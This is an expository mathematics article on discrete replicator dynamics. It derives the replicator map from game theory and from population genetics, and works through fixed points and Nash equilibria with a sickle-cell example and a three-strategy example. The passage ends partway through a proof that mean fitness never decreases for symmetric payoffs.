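# Discrete replicator dynamics: fixed points, rising mean fitness and convergence

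## Populations, payoffs and the update rule

The discrete replicator map is a rule, used in evolutionary game theory and mathematical population genetics, for calculating how the shares of competing types in a population change from one generation to the next. The types may be behavioural strategies or variants of a gene. Each type's share grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the population average, so a type earning 10 per cent more than the average increases its share by a tenth. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright developed the genetic version in the 1920s and early 1930s. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, arrived at the game version through the study of animal conflict. The name came later, and Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, takes the word "replicator" from Richard Dawkins, who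 used it for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and comes in variants whose properties influence the number of copies.

The update rule fits on one line, but its long-run behaviour is hard to infer from the formula. Mehta, Panageas and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Genetic Diversity*, ask whether gene shares converge from an arbitrary starting population and, if so, what the limits look like. The first steps towards an answer are to find the states that the rule leaves unchanged and to determine whether the average payoff can ever fall. The next are to show that a population approaches a single state rather than drifting forever among several, and to work out which state it approaches and how quickly. Losert and Akin (1983), in *Dynamics of Games and Genes*, showed that every population in the classical genetic model converges to an equilibrium. That model has a symmetry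 in its payoffs that games in general lack, so it is important to distinguish the results that need the symmetry from those that do not.

### States, payoffs and orbits

A population has $n$ strategies, numbered 1 to $n$. Its *state* $x$ is the list of shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1. The *simplex* is the set of all states. With two strategies it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle whose corners are the populations that contain only one strategy. A *face* of the simplex is the part where particular shares are zero, such as an edge of the triangle. The *support* of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share.

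The *payoff matrix* $A$ is a table whose entry $a_{ij}$ is the payoff to strategy $i$ when it meets strategy $j$. The entries are non-negative unless there is a note to the contrary. Individuals meet at random, so a user of strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$ with probability $x_j$ and earns on average

$$(Ax)_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j .$$

This is the *payoff to strategy i* in state $x$. It depends on the state, since a strategy that does well against a common opponent may do badly once that opponent is rare. The *mean fitness* is the average payoff in the whole population:

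$$m(x) = \sum_i x_i (Ax)_i = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}x_ix_j .$$

"Payoff" and "fitness" mean the same quantity here, because payoffs represent number of offspring or the chance of surviving to reproduce. The *payoff variance*, $V(x) = \sum_i x_i((Ax)_i - m(x))^2$, measures how much payoffs differ among the strategies present. Payoffs are *symmetric* when $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ for every pair, so that both players in an encounter receive the same payoff.

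With a prime to mark the next generation, the *replicator map* is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{(Ax)_i}{m(x)} .$$

Applying the update rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a sequence of states, the *orbit* of that starting state. A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Every corner of the simplex is a fixed point, because a population with one strategy has nothing else to copy. At any other fixed point, all strategies in use earn the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy would earn more.

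### Offspring that copy their parents

The map could be a mere postulate, but there are two standard ways to derive it, and they start from quite different biology.

Taylor and Jonker's is the simpler one. Their individuals are haploid, meaning that they carry a single copy of each gene. Each uses one strategy for life and leaves offspring that use the same strategy. Let $N_i$ be the number of individuals using strategy $i$ and $N$ the size of the population, so that $x_i = N_i/N$. Suppose that each user of strategy $i$ adds $r_i$ individuals to the population per generation. One that dies without offspring has $r_i = -1$. The next generation then contains

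$$N_i' = (1 + r_i)\,N_i$$

users of strategy $i$. The total grows by the factor $1 + \bar r$, where $\bar r = \sum_i x_i r_i$ is the average growth rate. Dividing the first number by the new total gives

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1 + r_i}{1 + \bar r} .$$

Taylor and Jonker set $r_i$ equal to the payoff $(Ax)_i$, which gives the replicator map with 1 added to every payoff. The added 1 is unnecessary if the payoff counts everyone an individual leaves to the next generation, including itself if it survives. Albrecht, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Evolutionary dynamics in discrete time for the perturbed positive definite replicator equation*. They multiply each count by fitness to get the next generation's count, and dividing by the new total gives the plain map.

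The size of the population does not affect the shares. They follow the same path whether the population doubles or halves every generation, because each share changes according to the ratio of that strategy's growth to the average growth.

The assumption of asexual reproduction is false for most animals, and Sigmund concedes that it looks unnatural at first. The defence is that in many important examples the sexual model keeps the essential features of the asexual one, and that so little was known about the genetics of behaviour that any more elaborate model would have been guesswork. Taylor and Jonker also mention a second mechanism, in which individuals switch to strategies that are doing well, but their head count does not cover that case, and a model of switching can lead to a different update rule.

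### One gene under random mating

The second derivation does not involve a game. In diploid species, each individual inherits one copy of a gene from each parent. For a gene with $n$ variants, or *alleles*, $x_i$ denotes the share of allele $i$ among all copies of the gene in the population. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (Bürger, 2013) follows these shares through one life cycle, from one generation of fertilised eggs to the next.

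If individuals mate without regard to the gene in question, the two alleles in a fertilised egg are independent draws from the gene pool, so a fraction $x_ix_j$ of the eggs carries allele $i$ from the mother and allele $j$ from the father. Biologists call these fractions the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, after G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg, who found them independently in 1908.

In the selection step, an individual with the pair $ij$ survives to adulthood with probability $a_{ij}$. The fraction of eggs that survive is therefore $\sum a_{ij}x_ix_j$, which is $m(x)$. Among the adults, the pair $ij$ has the share $a_{ij}x_ix_j/m(x)$.

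What remains is to count alleles among the adults. Half of the gene copies came from mothers and half from fathers, so the share of allele $i$ is

$$x_i' = \frac12\sum_j \frac{a_{ij}x_ix_j}{m(x)} + \frac12\sum_j \frac{a_{ji}x_jx_i}{m(x)} .$$

Sigmund points out that the genotypes $ij$ and $ji$ are identical, since it makes no difference to the organism which parent contributed which allele. Hence $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$, the two sums are equal, and the expression reduces to $x_i(Ax)_i/m(x)$. The adults then mate at random. This puts alleles into new pairs without changing how common each allele is, so the shares among the adults are also the shares among the next generation's eggs. Selection disturbs the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, but random mating restores them every generation, so it is enough to track the $n$ allele shares even though there are many more genotypes.

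In game terms, the symmetry $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ means that two alleles in the same body earn the same payoff, because they survive or die together. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes this kind of selection as a "partnership game" among the alleles of the gene pool. Animals in a contest can earn different payoffs, because one may win what the other loses. *Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer's lecture slides, therefore presents the genetic model as the symmetric special case of the map for games.

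In the genetic derivation, Bürger assumes that the population is large enough for chance fluctuations not to matter, that generations do not overlap (annual plants and many insects come close), and that survival probabilities stay constant over time, whatever the population's composition. Selection acts only through survival. Sigmund notes that if the number of offspring depends on the particular pair that mates, the equations are in general no longer of replicator type. The model also excludes mutation and recombination between genes.

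### A two-allele example and a three-strategy example

The best-known case of selection on a single gene is sickle-cell disease. Two copies of the sickle allele of the beta-globin gene cause the disease, while one copy gives partial protection against malaria. The University of Washington's *hw2 key* (2019), an answer sheet from a genetics course, compares the numbers of adults in an African sample with those expected under Hardy–Weinberg proportions. The sample had 25,374 adults with two ordinary copies (25,615 expected), 5,482 with one copy of each (4,967 expected) and 67 with two sickle copies (307 expected). The ratios of observed to expected numbers, 0.9906, 1.1037 and 0.2182 respectively, estimate the fitness of each genotype. Another of the university's answer sheets, *Homework 3 Key*, credits such estimates to Cavalli-Sforza and Bodmer's 1971 work on West African populations.

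Dividing all three numbers by the middle one, and rounding, gives a convenient matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Allele 1 is the ordinary one and allele 2 the sickle allele. Suppose, unrealistically, that they start out equally common, at $x = (0.5,\ 0.5)$. The payoffs are

$$(Ax)_1 = 0.9\cdot 0.5 + 1\cdot 0.5 = 0.95, \qquad (Ax)_2 = 1\cdot 0.5 + 0.2\cdot 0.5 = 0.6 .$$

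The mean fitness is their average, 0.775, so 77.5 per cent as many individuals survive as would if everyone had one copy of each allele. After one generation the ordinary allele has the share $0.5 \cdot 0.95/0.775 \approx 0.613$ and the sickle allele has the remaining 0.387. The mean fitness rises to about 0.843. This rise is not a coincidence, although one step in one example proves nothing about other steps or other matrices.

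Two alleles leave only a line segment to move along. For questions that need more room, a matrix with three strategies will serve:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It too is symmetric, though its entries are simply round numbers with no data behind them.

### Basic properties of the map

Some facts follow from the formula with hardly any work, and most of them hold for every non-negative payoff matrix, symmetric or not.

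The new shares are non-negative, and they sum to 1 because $\sum_i x_i(Ax)_i = m(x)$ by definition. The map therefore stays in the simplex wherever it is defined, which requires $m(x) > 0$. If nobody in the population earns a payoff, the formula gives 0/0. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) likewise requires strictly positive fitness for every strategy in every population in the Moran process, a related model in which chance affects who reproduces.

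For the replicator map with non-negative payoffs, the condition holds exactly when every diagonal entry of $A$ is positive. At corner $i$ everyone uses strategy $i$ and the mean fitness is $a_{ii}$, so the map is undefined there if $a_{ii} = 0$. If every $a_{ii}$ is positive, then $m(x) \geq \sum_i a_{ii}x_i^2 > 0$ at every state. Both examples have positive diagonal entries.

A strategy with share zero keeps share zero, because the formula multiplies the old share by a factor. The map has no mutation, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* states that replicator dynamics "does not invent new strategies". A population that starts on a face of the simplex therefore stays on it and follows a replicator map for the smaller set of strategies. With a positive diagonal, a strategy that is present earns at least $a_{ii}x_i > 0$, so its share stays positive. The support of the population then never changes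 along an orbit, and a strategy can die out only in the limit.

Often the most useful way to look at the map is through the ratio of two shares. Write the formula for $x_i'$ and for $x_j'$, divide one by the other, and the mean fitness cancels:

$$\frac{x_i'}{x_j'} = \frac{x_i}{x_j}\cdot\frac{(Ax)_i}{(Ax)_j} .$$

Other strategies affect the ratio of two strategies' frequencies only through the payoffs. In the sickle-cell example, this ratio starts at 1, and one generation multiplies it by $0.95/0.6 \approx 1.58$, which matches the ratio of the new frequencies, $0.613/0.387$, up to rounding.

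If the ratio of payoffs stays constant, this multiplication compounds like interest. Bürger works out the case in which a genotype's fitness is the product of two numbers, one for each of its alleles. If one allele's number is 5 per cent larger than its rival's, the ratio of their shares grows about 131-fold in 100 generations. With a 50 per cent advantage, it grows nearly 58-fold in ten generations. The subject is difficult because payoffs generally change as the shares change, so the factor in the ratio rule may be above 1 in one generation and below 1 later on.

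The unit of payoff is arbitrary. Multiplying every entry of $A$ by the same positive number multiplies both $(Ax)_i$ and $m(x)$ by that number and leaves their quotient unchanged. This justifies the division by 1.1037 in the sickle-cell example.

### Background payoffs and continuous time

Adding a constant to every payoff is another matter. Let the constant be $C > 0$. Since the shares sum to 1, each $(Ax)_i$ rises by $C$, and so does the mean fitness. The map becomes

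$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{C + (Ax)_i}{C + m(x)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_i' - x_i = \frac{x_i\,\big((Ax)_i - m(x)\big)}{C + m(x)} .$$

In the second formula, $C$ appears only in the denominator. From any given state, it multiplies the step by $m/(m + C)$, which shortens the step without changing its direction. The fixed points do not depend on $C$, because the step is zero exactly when the numerator is zero for every $i$. From $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ in the sickle-cell example, the share of the ordinary allele rises by 0.113 when $C = 0$, by 0.049 when $C = 1$ and by 0.009 when $C = 9$.

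Hofbauer and Sigmund call $C$ a "background payoff", meaning roughly the reproductive success an individual would have without the game. The game adds to or subtracts from this amount, so a large enough $C$ keeps the map positive even when $A$ has negative entries. In Taylor and Jonker's derivation, $C = 1$. In the Moran-process paper, fitness is $(1 - w) + w \cdot \text{payoff}$, where the weight $w$ measures how much the game matters. Because the unit of payoff is arbitrary in the replicator map, one can divide this expression by $w$, which gives a background payoff of $C = (1 - w)/w$. For example, $w = 1/10$ gives $C = 9$.

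As $C$ grows, the steps shrink towards nothing, and it takes more and more generations to cover the same distance. Suppose, then, that a generation lasts only $h = 1/C$ units of time. The change per unit of time is

$$\frac{x_i' - x_i}{h} = \frac{x_i\,\big((Ax)_i - m(x)\big)}{1 + h\,m(x)},$$

and letting $h$ go to zero, as Hofbauer does, yields a differential equation, the *continuous-time replicator equation*:

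$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\big((Ax)_i - m(x)\big) .$$

In the sickle-cell example, the right-hand side for the ordinary allele is 0.0875 at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The discrete map changes that allele's frequency by 0.081 per unit of time when $C = 9$ and by 0.087 when $C = 99$.

Other authors describe the same limit differently. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, begin with a head count in which each individual adds $\delta$ times its payoff in offspring during a generation of length $\delta$, and then let $\delta$ shrink. Bürger writes fitnesses as $1 + s\,m_{ij}$ with a small $s$, where the numbers $m_{ij}$ serve as payoffs in the limit. Dividing by $s$ shows that this is equivalent to setting $C = 1/s$. In biological terms, the differential equation approximates the discrete map when selection is weak, that is, when all genotypes have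 nearly the same fitness.

In the differential equation, adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect because the constant cancels from $(Ax)_i - m(x)$, while multiplying all payoffs by 2 makes the population move twice as fast along the same path. With discrete generations, multiplying all payoffs by a constant has no effect, but adding one changes the pace.

Calculus makes the continuous equation easier to handle, and more of the literature deals with it. Albrecht and colleagues observe that authors often justify claims about discrete generations indirectly, by proving them in continuous time and relying on the approximation. For genes, however, the discrete model is better justified, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Bürger explains that the continuous version would follow exactly only if Hardy–Weinberg proportions held at every instant. They generally do not when births and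 deaths occur continuously, and a rigorous treatment of overlapping generations has to include age structure. The approximation is also of little use for a population whose steps are large, as in the sickle-cell example. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that other update rules with the same continuous limit can become chaotic when the steps are long. Results about the discrete map therefore need their own proofs.

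## Finding the fixed points

The discrete map and the differential equation have the same fixed points, so results on finding them carry over directly from the continuous-time literature. Fixed points matter because they are the only states a population can converge to. Suppose an orbit approaches a state $p$. Applying the map to every state in the orbit gives the same orbit without its first state, which also approaches $p$. Because the map is continuous, this new sequence must also approach the image of $p$. The map therefore leaves $p$ unchanged.

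### The equal-payoff condition

**Theorem.** Let $m(x) > 0$. The state $x$ is a fixed point of the replicator map if and only if every strategy in its support earns the mean fitness:

$$(Ax)_i = m(x) \quad\text{whenever } x_i > 0 .$$

*Proof.* Suppose first that $x$ is fixed, so that $x_i(Ax)_i/m(x) = x_i$ for every $i$. If $x_i > 0$, dividing both sides by $x_i$ gives $(Ax)_i = m(x)$. For the other direction, suppose that every strategy in the support earns $m(x)$. The map multiplies the share of each of these strategies by $m(x)/m(x) = 1$. All other shares are zero and remain zero. So $x' = x$. ∎

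It is enough to check that all the strategies in use earn the same amount. If they all earn $c$, their weighted average $m(x)$ is also $c$, so the mean need not be computed separately. Equivalently, the payoff variance $V(x)$ is zero. $V(x)$ is a sum of squared deviations from the mean, weighted by the shares, so it is zero exactly when every strategy in use earns the mean.

The proof does not use the symmetry $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ or require payoffs to come from a matrix. Taylor and Jonker define an equilibrium state as one where all strategies in use are equally fit, and they allow the fitness of a strategy to be any function of the state. A payoff matrix makes the equations linear and therefore easy to solve.

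The assumption $m(x) > 0$ is needed, however, because the discrete map is undefined at a state where nobody earns a payoff. Such a state satisfies the equal-payoff condition and is a rest point of the differential equation. Anyone applying a continuous-time paper's list of rest points to the discrete map therefore has to remove these states first.

### Solving one support at a time

The theorem reduces the search to a finite list of linear problems, one for each possible support. For a support of $k$ strategies, all other shares are zero, the payoffs within the support must be equal, and the shares must sum to 1. These conditions give $k$ linear equations in $k$ unknowns. We keep a solution only if all $k$ shares are positive, because a share cannot be negative and a solution with a zero share belongs to a smaller support.

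Sets with one strategy need no calculation, since every corner is fixed. For two strategies the equal-payoff equation is $a_{11}x_1 + a_{12}x_2 = a_{21}x_1 + a_{22}x_2$, which gives

$$x_1 = \frac{a_{12} - a_{22}}{(a_{12} - a_{22}) + (a_{21} - a_{11})}$$

as long as the denominator is not zero. Both shares are positive exactly when the two differences in the denominator have the same sign. In the sickle-cell example they are 0.8 and 0.1, so the ordinary allele has the share $8/9$ and the sickle allele $1/9$. Both alleles earn about 0.911 there. In genetic terms, the differences compare an individual carrying one copy of each allele with the two kinds that carry a double copy. As Bürger explains, a fixed point with both alleles present exists only if the mixed individual is fitter than both of the others or less fit than both.

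Larger supports call for a general method. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, solve the equations with Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system through determinants. Form a square matrix whose first $n-1$ rows are the differences between neighbouring rows of $A$ (row 1 minus row 2, row 2 minus row 3 and so on) and whose last row consists of ones. For each entry $i$ of the last row, delete that row and column $i$, take the determinant of what remains, and multiply it by $(-1)^{n+i}$. Call the result $C_i$. If the $C_i$ do not sum to zero, the unique solution is

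$$x_i = \frac{C_i}{C_1 + \dots + C_n} .$$

All shares are positive exactly when the $C_i$ are all nonzero and have the same sign. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be exactly one fixed point with every strategy present. For a smaller support, the same method applies to the rows and columns of $A$ for the strategies in that support.

### The three-strategy example in full

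The matrix was

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and there are seven possible supports. The three corners are fixed, with mean fitness 1, 2 and 3, the diagonal entries.

When only strategies 1 and 2 are present, their payoffs are $x_1 + 3x_2$ and $3x_1 + 2x_2$. These are equal when $x_2 = 2x_1$, so the fixed point is $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$, where both strategies earn $1/3 + 2 = 7/3$.

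When only strategies 2 and 3 are present, their payoffs are $2x_2 + x_3$ and $x_2 + 3x_3$. These are equal when $x_2 = 2x_3$, which gives the fixed point $(0,\ 2/3,\ 1/3)$ with mean fitness $5/3$.

On the edge between strategies 1 and 3, strategy 1 earns $x_1 + 2x_3$ and strategy 3 earns $2x_1 + 3x_3$. Strategy 3 always earns $x_1 + x_3 = 1$ more, so no state inside this edge is fixed.

*All three strategies.* The row differences are $(-2, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -2)$. The recipe gives $C_1 = C_2 = C_3 = -3$, so the fixed point is the centre of the triangle, $(1/3,\ 1/3,\ 1/3)$. This point can also be found without the recipe, because each row of $A$ sums to 6 and so every strategy earns $6/3 = 2$ when the shares are equal.

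That makes six fixed points, one for every support except the edge between strategies 1 and 3.

### How many there can be

The example has at most one fixed point per support, as one should normally expect. Zeeman gives a short proof in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*. Suppose that all strategies are present at a fixed point $x$. Then all entries of $Ax$ are equal, so $Ax$ is a multiple of the vector $u = (1, \dots, 1)$. If $A$ has an inverse, $x$ must be a multiple of $A^{-1}u$, and at most one such multiple has coordinates that sum to 1. The same argument works for any smaller support if the block of $A$ formed by the rows and columns of that support has an inverse.

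A block has no inverse only if its determinant is zero. This is a polynomial equation in the payoffs, and an arbitrarily small change in them will usually break it. The bound of one fixed point per support is therefore *generic*, meaning that it holds for all matrices outside a negligible set. It is also generic among symmetric matrices. This does not follow from the general statement, because symmetric matrices are themselves a negligible set among all matrices. But the identity matrix is symmetric and all its blocks have determinant 1, so none of the determinant polynomials is zero for every symmetric matrix, and the exceptions are negligible among these matrices too.

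Since $n$ strategies have $2^n - 1$ non-empty supports, there are generically at most $2^n - 1$ fixed points. There are exactly this many when the payoff matrix is the identity, because each strategy's payoff then equals its share. Strategies with equal shares therefore earn equal payoffs, so every face has a fixed point at its centre.

In the exceptional cases there may be infinitely many fixed points. Zeeman shows that if $x$ and $y$ are two fixed points with all strategies present, every state on the line between them is fixed. All strategies earn the same payoff at each of these points, say $b$ at $x$ and $c$ at $y$. Payoffs are linear in the state, so every strategy earns $tb + (1-t)c$ at the mixture $tx + (1-t)y$, which is therefore also fixed. The same holds for two fixed points that share a smaller support, so a support has no fixed point, exactly one, or a continuum of them. The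 argument does not apply to fixed points with different supports. In the example, corners 1 and 3 are both fixed, but no state between them is.

The extreme case is a matrix with all payoffs equal, for which every state is fixed. A more realistic case arises when two strategies do the same thing. Suppose that the ordinary allele in the sickle-cell example comes in two variants with no effect on survival, which gives the matrix

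$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 0.9 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sickle allele must still have the share $1/9$, but the two ordinary variants can divide the remaining $8/9$ in any proportion, so these fixed points form a segment from $(8/9,\ 0,\ 1/9)$ to $(0,\ 8/9,\ 1/9)$. Every point on the edge without the sickle allele is also fixed. Such matrices matter because genes do have variants that make no difference to survival, and because lines of fixed points are the main obstacle to proving that each population approaches a single state.

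Zeeman proves that if a game has an isolated fixed point with all strategies present, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs. Small enough errors in estimated payoffs therefore do not eliminate such a point. In the sickle-cell example, using the unrounded fitnesses moves the ordinary allele's share at the fixed point only from 0.889 to 0.887. By contrast, a small change in the payoffs can remove all of a line of fixed points except its ends.

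### Fixed points and Nash equilibria

In symbols, a state is a Nash equilibrium when

$$(Ax)_i = \max_k\, (Ax)_k \quad\text{whenever } x_i > 0 .$$

More precisely, this is a *symmetric* Nash equilibrium, in which both players in an encounter draw their strategies from the same mixture $x$. All strategies in use then earn the same payoff, so every such equilibrium is a fixed point, but not every fixed point is such an equilibrium. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) attribute this difference to the map never introducing an unused strategy.

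A fixed point at which all strategies are present is a Nash equilibrium. To check whether a fixed point on the boundary of the simplex is also one, we compare the payoff each missing strategy would earn with the mean payoff. The comparison for the three-strategy example follows.

| Fixed point | Payoffs to strategies 1, 2, 3 | Mean fitness | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $1,\ 3,\ 2$ | $1$ | No: 2 and 3 would earn more |
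| $(0, 1, 0)$ | $3,\ 2,\ 1$ | $2$ | No: 1 would earn more |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $2,\ 1,\ 3$ | $3$ | Yes |
| $(1/3, 2/3, 0)$ | $7/3,\ 7/3,\ 4/3$ | $7/3$ | Yes |
| $(0, 2/3, 1/3)$ | $8/3,\ 5/3,\ 5/3$ | $5/3$ | No: 1 would earn more |
| $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ | $2,\ 2,\ 2$ | $2$ | Yes |

While a strategy is rare, the map multiplies its share each generation by about its fitness divided by the mean fitness. If a few users of strategy 1 arrive in a population at $(0,\ 2/3,\ 1/3)$, this factor is $(8/3)/(5/3) = 1.6$, so their share grows and the population leaves the fixed point. For a few users of strategy 3 at $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$, the factor is $(4/3)/(7/3) \approx 0.57$, so their share shrinks. The Nash condition thus rules out some fixed points as places where a population can stay once newcomers arrive, but it does not determine which of the remaining ones attract.

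Hofbauer and Sigmund mention a fact that helps check such a table. If all Nash equilibria of a game are *regular*, meaning that the derivative matrix of the replicator equation is invertible at each of them, the game has an odd number of them. The example has three, and the sickle-cell matrix has one, the mixture $(8/9,\ 1/9)$. Neither corner is an equilibrium of the sickle-cell matrix, because the absent allele would have fitness 1 there, higher than that of the allele present.

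Whether a state is fixed depends only on the payoffs among the strategies in use, but whether it is a Nash equilibrium also depends on what the unused strategies would earn. Beretta, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2023), in *On Generalized KKT Points for the Motzkin-Straus Program*, illustrate this with payoffs taken from a graph, a set of points some of which are linked. Linked points earn 1 from each other, unlinked points earn nothing from each other, and each point earns a constant from itself, say $1/2$. Suppose there are three points, and points 1 and 2 are linked. At the state $(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0)$, points 1 and 2 each earn $3/4$, so the state is fixed. If point 3 has no links, it would earn 0, and the state is a Nash equilibrium. If point 3 is linked to both of the others, it would earn 1, and the state is still fixed but is not a Nash equilibrium.

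### Fixed points as critical points of mean fitness

Only the genetic interpretation has required symmetric payoffs so far. When payoffs are symmetric, we can also describe the fixed points using the mean fitness $m$, viewed as a surface over the simplex.

Fix a support $S$ and look for the critical points of $m$ among the states with that support, the points where $m$ is momentarily level in every direction that keeps to the face. The shares must sum to 1, so the standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown $\lambda$ that takes care of the constraint. Form

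$$L = m(x) - \lambda\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

and set its derivative with respect to each $x_i$ in the support to zero. The share $x_i$ enters $m(x) = \sum a_{ij}x_ix_j$ through both the row and the column of strategy $i$, so

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + \sum_j a_{ji}x_j = 2(Ax)_i ,$$

where the last step uses $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$. The condition becomes $2(Ax)_i = \lambda$ for every $i$ in $S$. All strategies in use therefore earn $\lambda/2$, and this common payoff is $m(x)$. That is the equal-payoff condition again. Every step also works in reverse, so for symmetric payoffs the fixed points are exactly the critical points of $m$ on the faces to which they belong. A corner counts as a critical point because its face has no other states to compare it with.

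If a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population moves from strategy $j$ to strategy $i$, mean fitness changes by $2\varepsilon\big((Ax)_i - (Ax)_j\big)$ to first order. This change is zero for every pair of strategies in use exactly when all of those strategies have the same fitness.

In the three-strategy example, let $s$ be the share of the lower-numbered strategy on each edge. Mean fitness is then

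- $2 + 2s - 3s^2$ between strategies 1 and 2, with a maximum of $7/3$ at $s = 1/3$;
- $3 - 4s + 3s^2$ between strategies 2 and 3, with a minimum of $5/3$ at $s = 2/3$;
- $3 - 2s$ between strategies 1 and 3, which is a straight line without a critical point.

These are the same fixed points as before, and the empty edge now has a geometric explanation. The centre of the triangle is a saddle of mean fitness, which falls from 2 to $2 - 3t^2$ when a share $t$ moves from strategy 2 to strategy 1, and rises from 2 to $2 + 3t^2$ when the same share moves from strategy 3 to strategy 2.

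Without symmetry the two descriptions come apart. The hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal contests, has payoffs such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

where strategy 1 (hawk) fights and strategy 2 (dove) gives way. Payoffs are equal at $(1/2,\ 1/2)$, where both strategies earn 2.5. With a share $s$ of hawks, however, the mean fitness is $3 - 2s^2$. It is falling at $s = 1/2$, and a population of doves alone would earn 3. The mixed state is fixed, but it is not a critical point of mean fitness.

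When payoffs are symmetric, the Nash condition also has a counterpart in optimisation, the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*. These extend Lagrange's method to constraints such as $x_i \geq 0$, and every maximum of $m$ on the whole simplex must satisfy them. Each constraint $x_i \geq 0$ has a multiplier $\mu_i$, which must not be negative and must be zero if strategy $i$ is in use. For an unused strategy, $\mu_i = 2\big(m(x) - (Ax)_i\big)$, twice the amount by which its payoff would fall short of the mean. Requiring $\mu_i \geq 0$ therefore means that no unused strategy would earn more than the mean, so the KKT points are the symmetric Nash equilibria. Beretta and colleagues call the states that satisfy all the conditions except $\mu_i \geq 0$ *generalised* KKT points, and these are the fixed points.

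Checking every support is practical for a handful of strategies, but twenty strategies already have 1,048,575 supports. Finding a fixed point is trivial because every corner is one. Finding one that also meets the condition on unused strategies can be hard, as the link to optimisation shows. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) proves that computing even an approximate KKT point of a quadratic function on the simplex is complete for CLS, a class of search problems that includes finding approximate stationary points of smooth functions. A fast general method for computing these approximate KKT points would therefore give fast methods for every problem in the class.

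## Proving that mean fitness never decreases

With a symmetric payoff matrix, a state is a fixed point exactly when mean fitness has zero slope there in every direction within the face of the simplex spanned by the strategies present. From any other state, one step of the replicator map increases mean fitness.

**Theorem.** Let $A$ be symmetric with non-negative entries, and let $m(x) > 0$. Then $m(x') \geq m(x)$, with equality only if $x$ is a fixed point.

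Hofbauer and many others call this the fundamental theorem of natural selection, although R. A. Fisher's own 1930 statement was different. So no population can cycle, because returning to a state it has left would mean losing the mean fitness it had gained.

The assumption of non-negative entries barely restricts the theorem, because adding a large enough background payoff $C$ makes every entry non-negative. The theorem then implies that $m + C$ never falls, so $m$ never falls either. The symmetry assumption is a real restriction, because most games do not satisfy it.

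### Why a step could go too far

In continuous time the corresponding result takes one line. Write $w_i$ for the payoff $(Ax)_i$ and $m$ for $m(x)$. For symmetric payoffs the derivative of mean fitness with respect to $x_i$ is $2w_i$, so along the replicator equation

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sum_i 2w_i\,x_i(w_i - m) = 2V(x) \geq 0 .$$

The discrete map sets off in the same uphill direction, but it jumps to $x'$ without passing through the states in between. A jump can clear a peak and land lower down on the other side. To see what has to be ruled out, let $d = x' - x$ be the step, so that $d_i = x_i(w_i - m)/m$. Mean fitness is quadratic in the shares, and at a fraction $t$ of the way along the step it equals

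$$m(x + td) = m + \frac{2V(x)}{m}\,t + Q\,t^2, \qquad Q = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}d_id_j .$$

At $t = 1$ this gives an exact formula for the change over one generation, which appears in a short note by Seneta (1986), in *An Inequality from Genetics*:

$$m(x') - m(x) = \frac{2V(x)}{m} + Q .$$

The first term is never negative, but $Q$ can be. The theorem amounts to the claim that $Q$ never outweighs the first term.

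It can come quite close. Suppose that a gene has two alleles and that every individual with two copies of the same one dies, so that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map is undefined at the two corners. From any other state, the formula gives $x_1' = x_1x_2/(2x_1x_2) = 1/2$, so the population reaches the maximum of mean fitness in one generation. A rule that moved in the same direction but two and a half times as far would take $(0.7,\ 0.3)$ to $(0.2,\ 0.8)$, and mean fitness would fall from 0.42 to 0.32. The proof therefore has to use the length of the replicator step as well as its direction.

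### The proof

*Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments* (Mehta, Piliouras and colleagues, 2015) generalises a proof from Yuri Lyubich's 1992 book on the mathematics of population genetics. The argument below is the one-population case of the generalised proof. We show that $m^2\,m(x') \geq m^3$ and then divide by $m^2$.

Substituting $x_i' = x_iw_i/m$ into the formula for mean fitness clears the denominators:

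$$m^2\,m(x') = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,x_ix_j\,w_iw_j .$$

Now write out one of the two payoffs, $w_i = \sum_k a_{ik}x_k$. This turns the right-hand side into a triple sum,

$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ij}a_{ik}\,x_ix_jx_k\,w_j .$$

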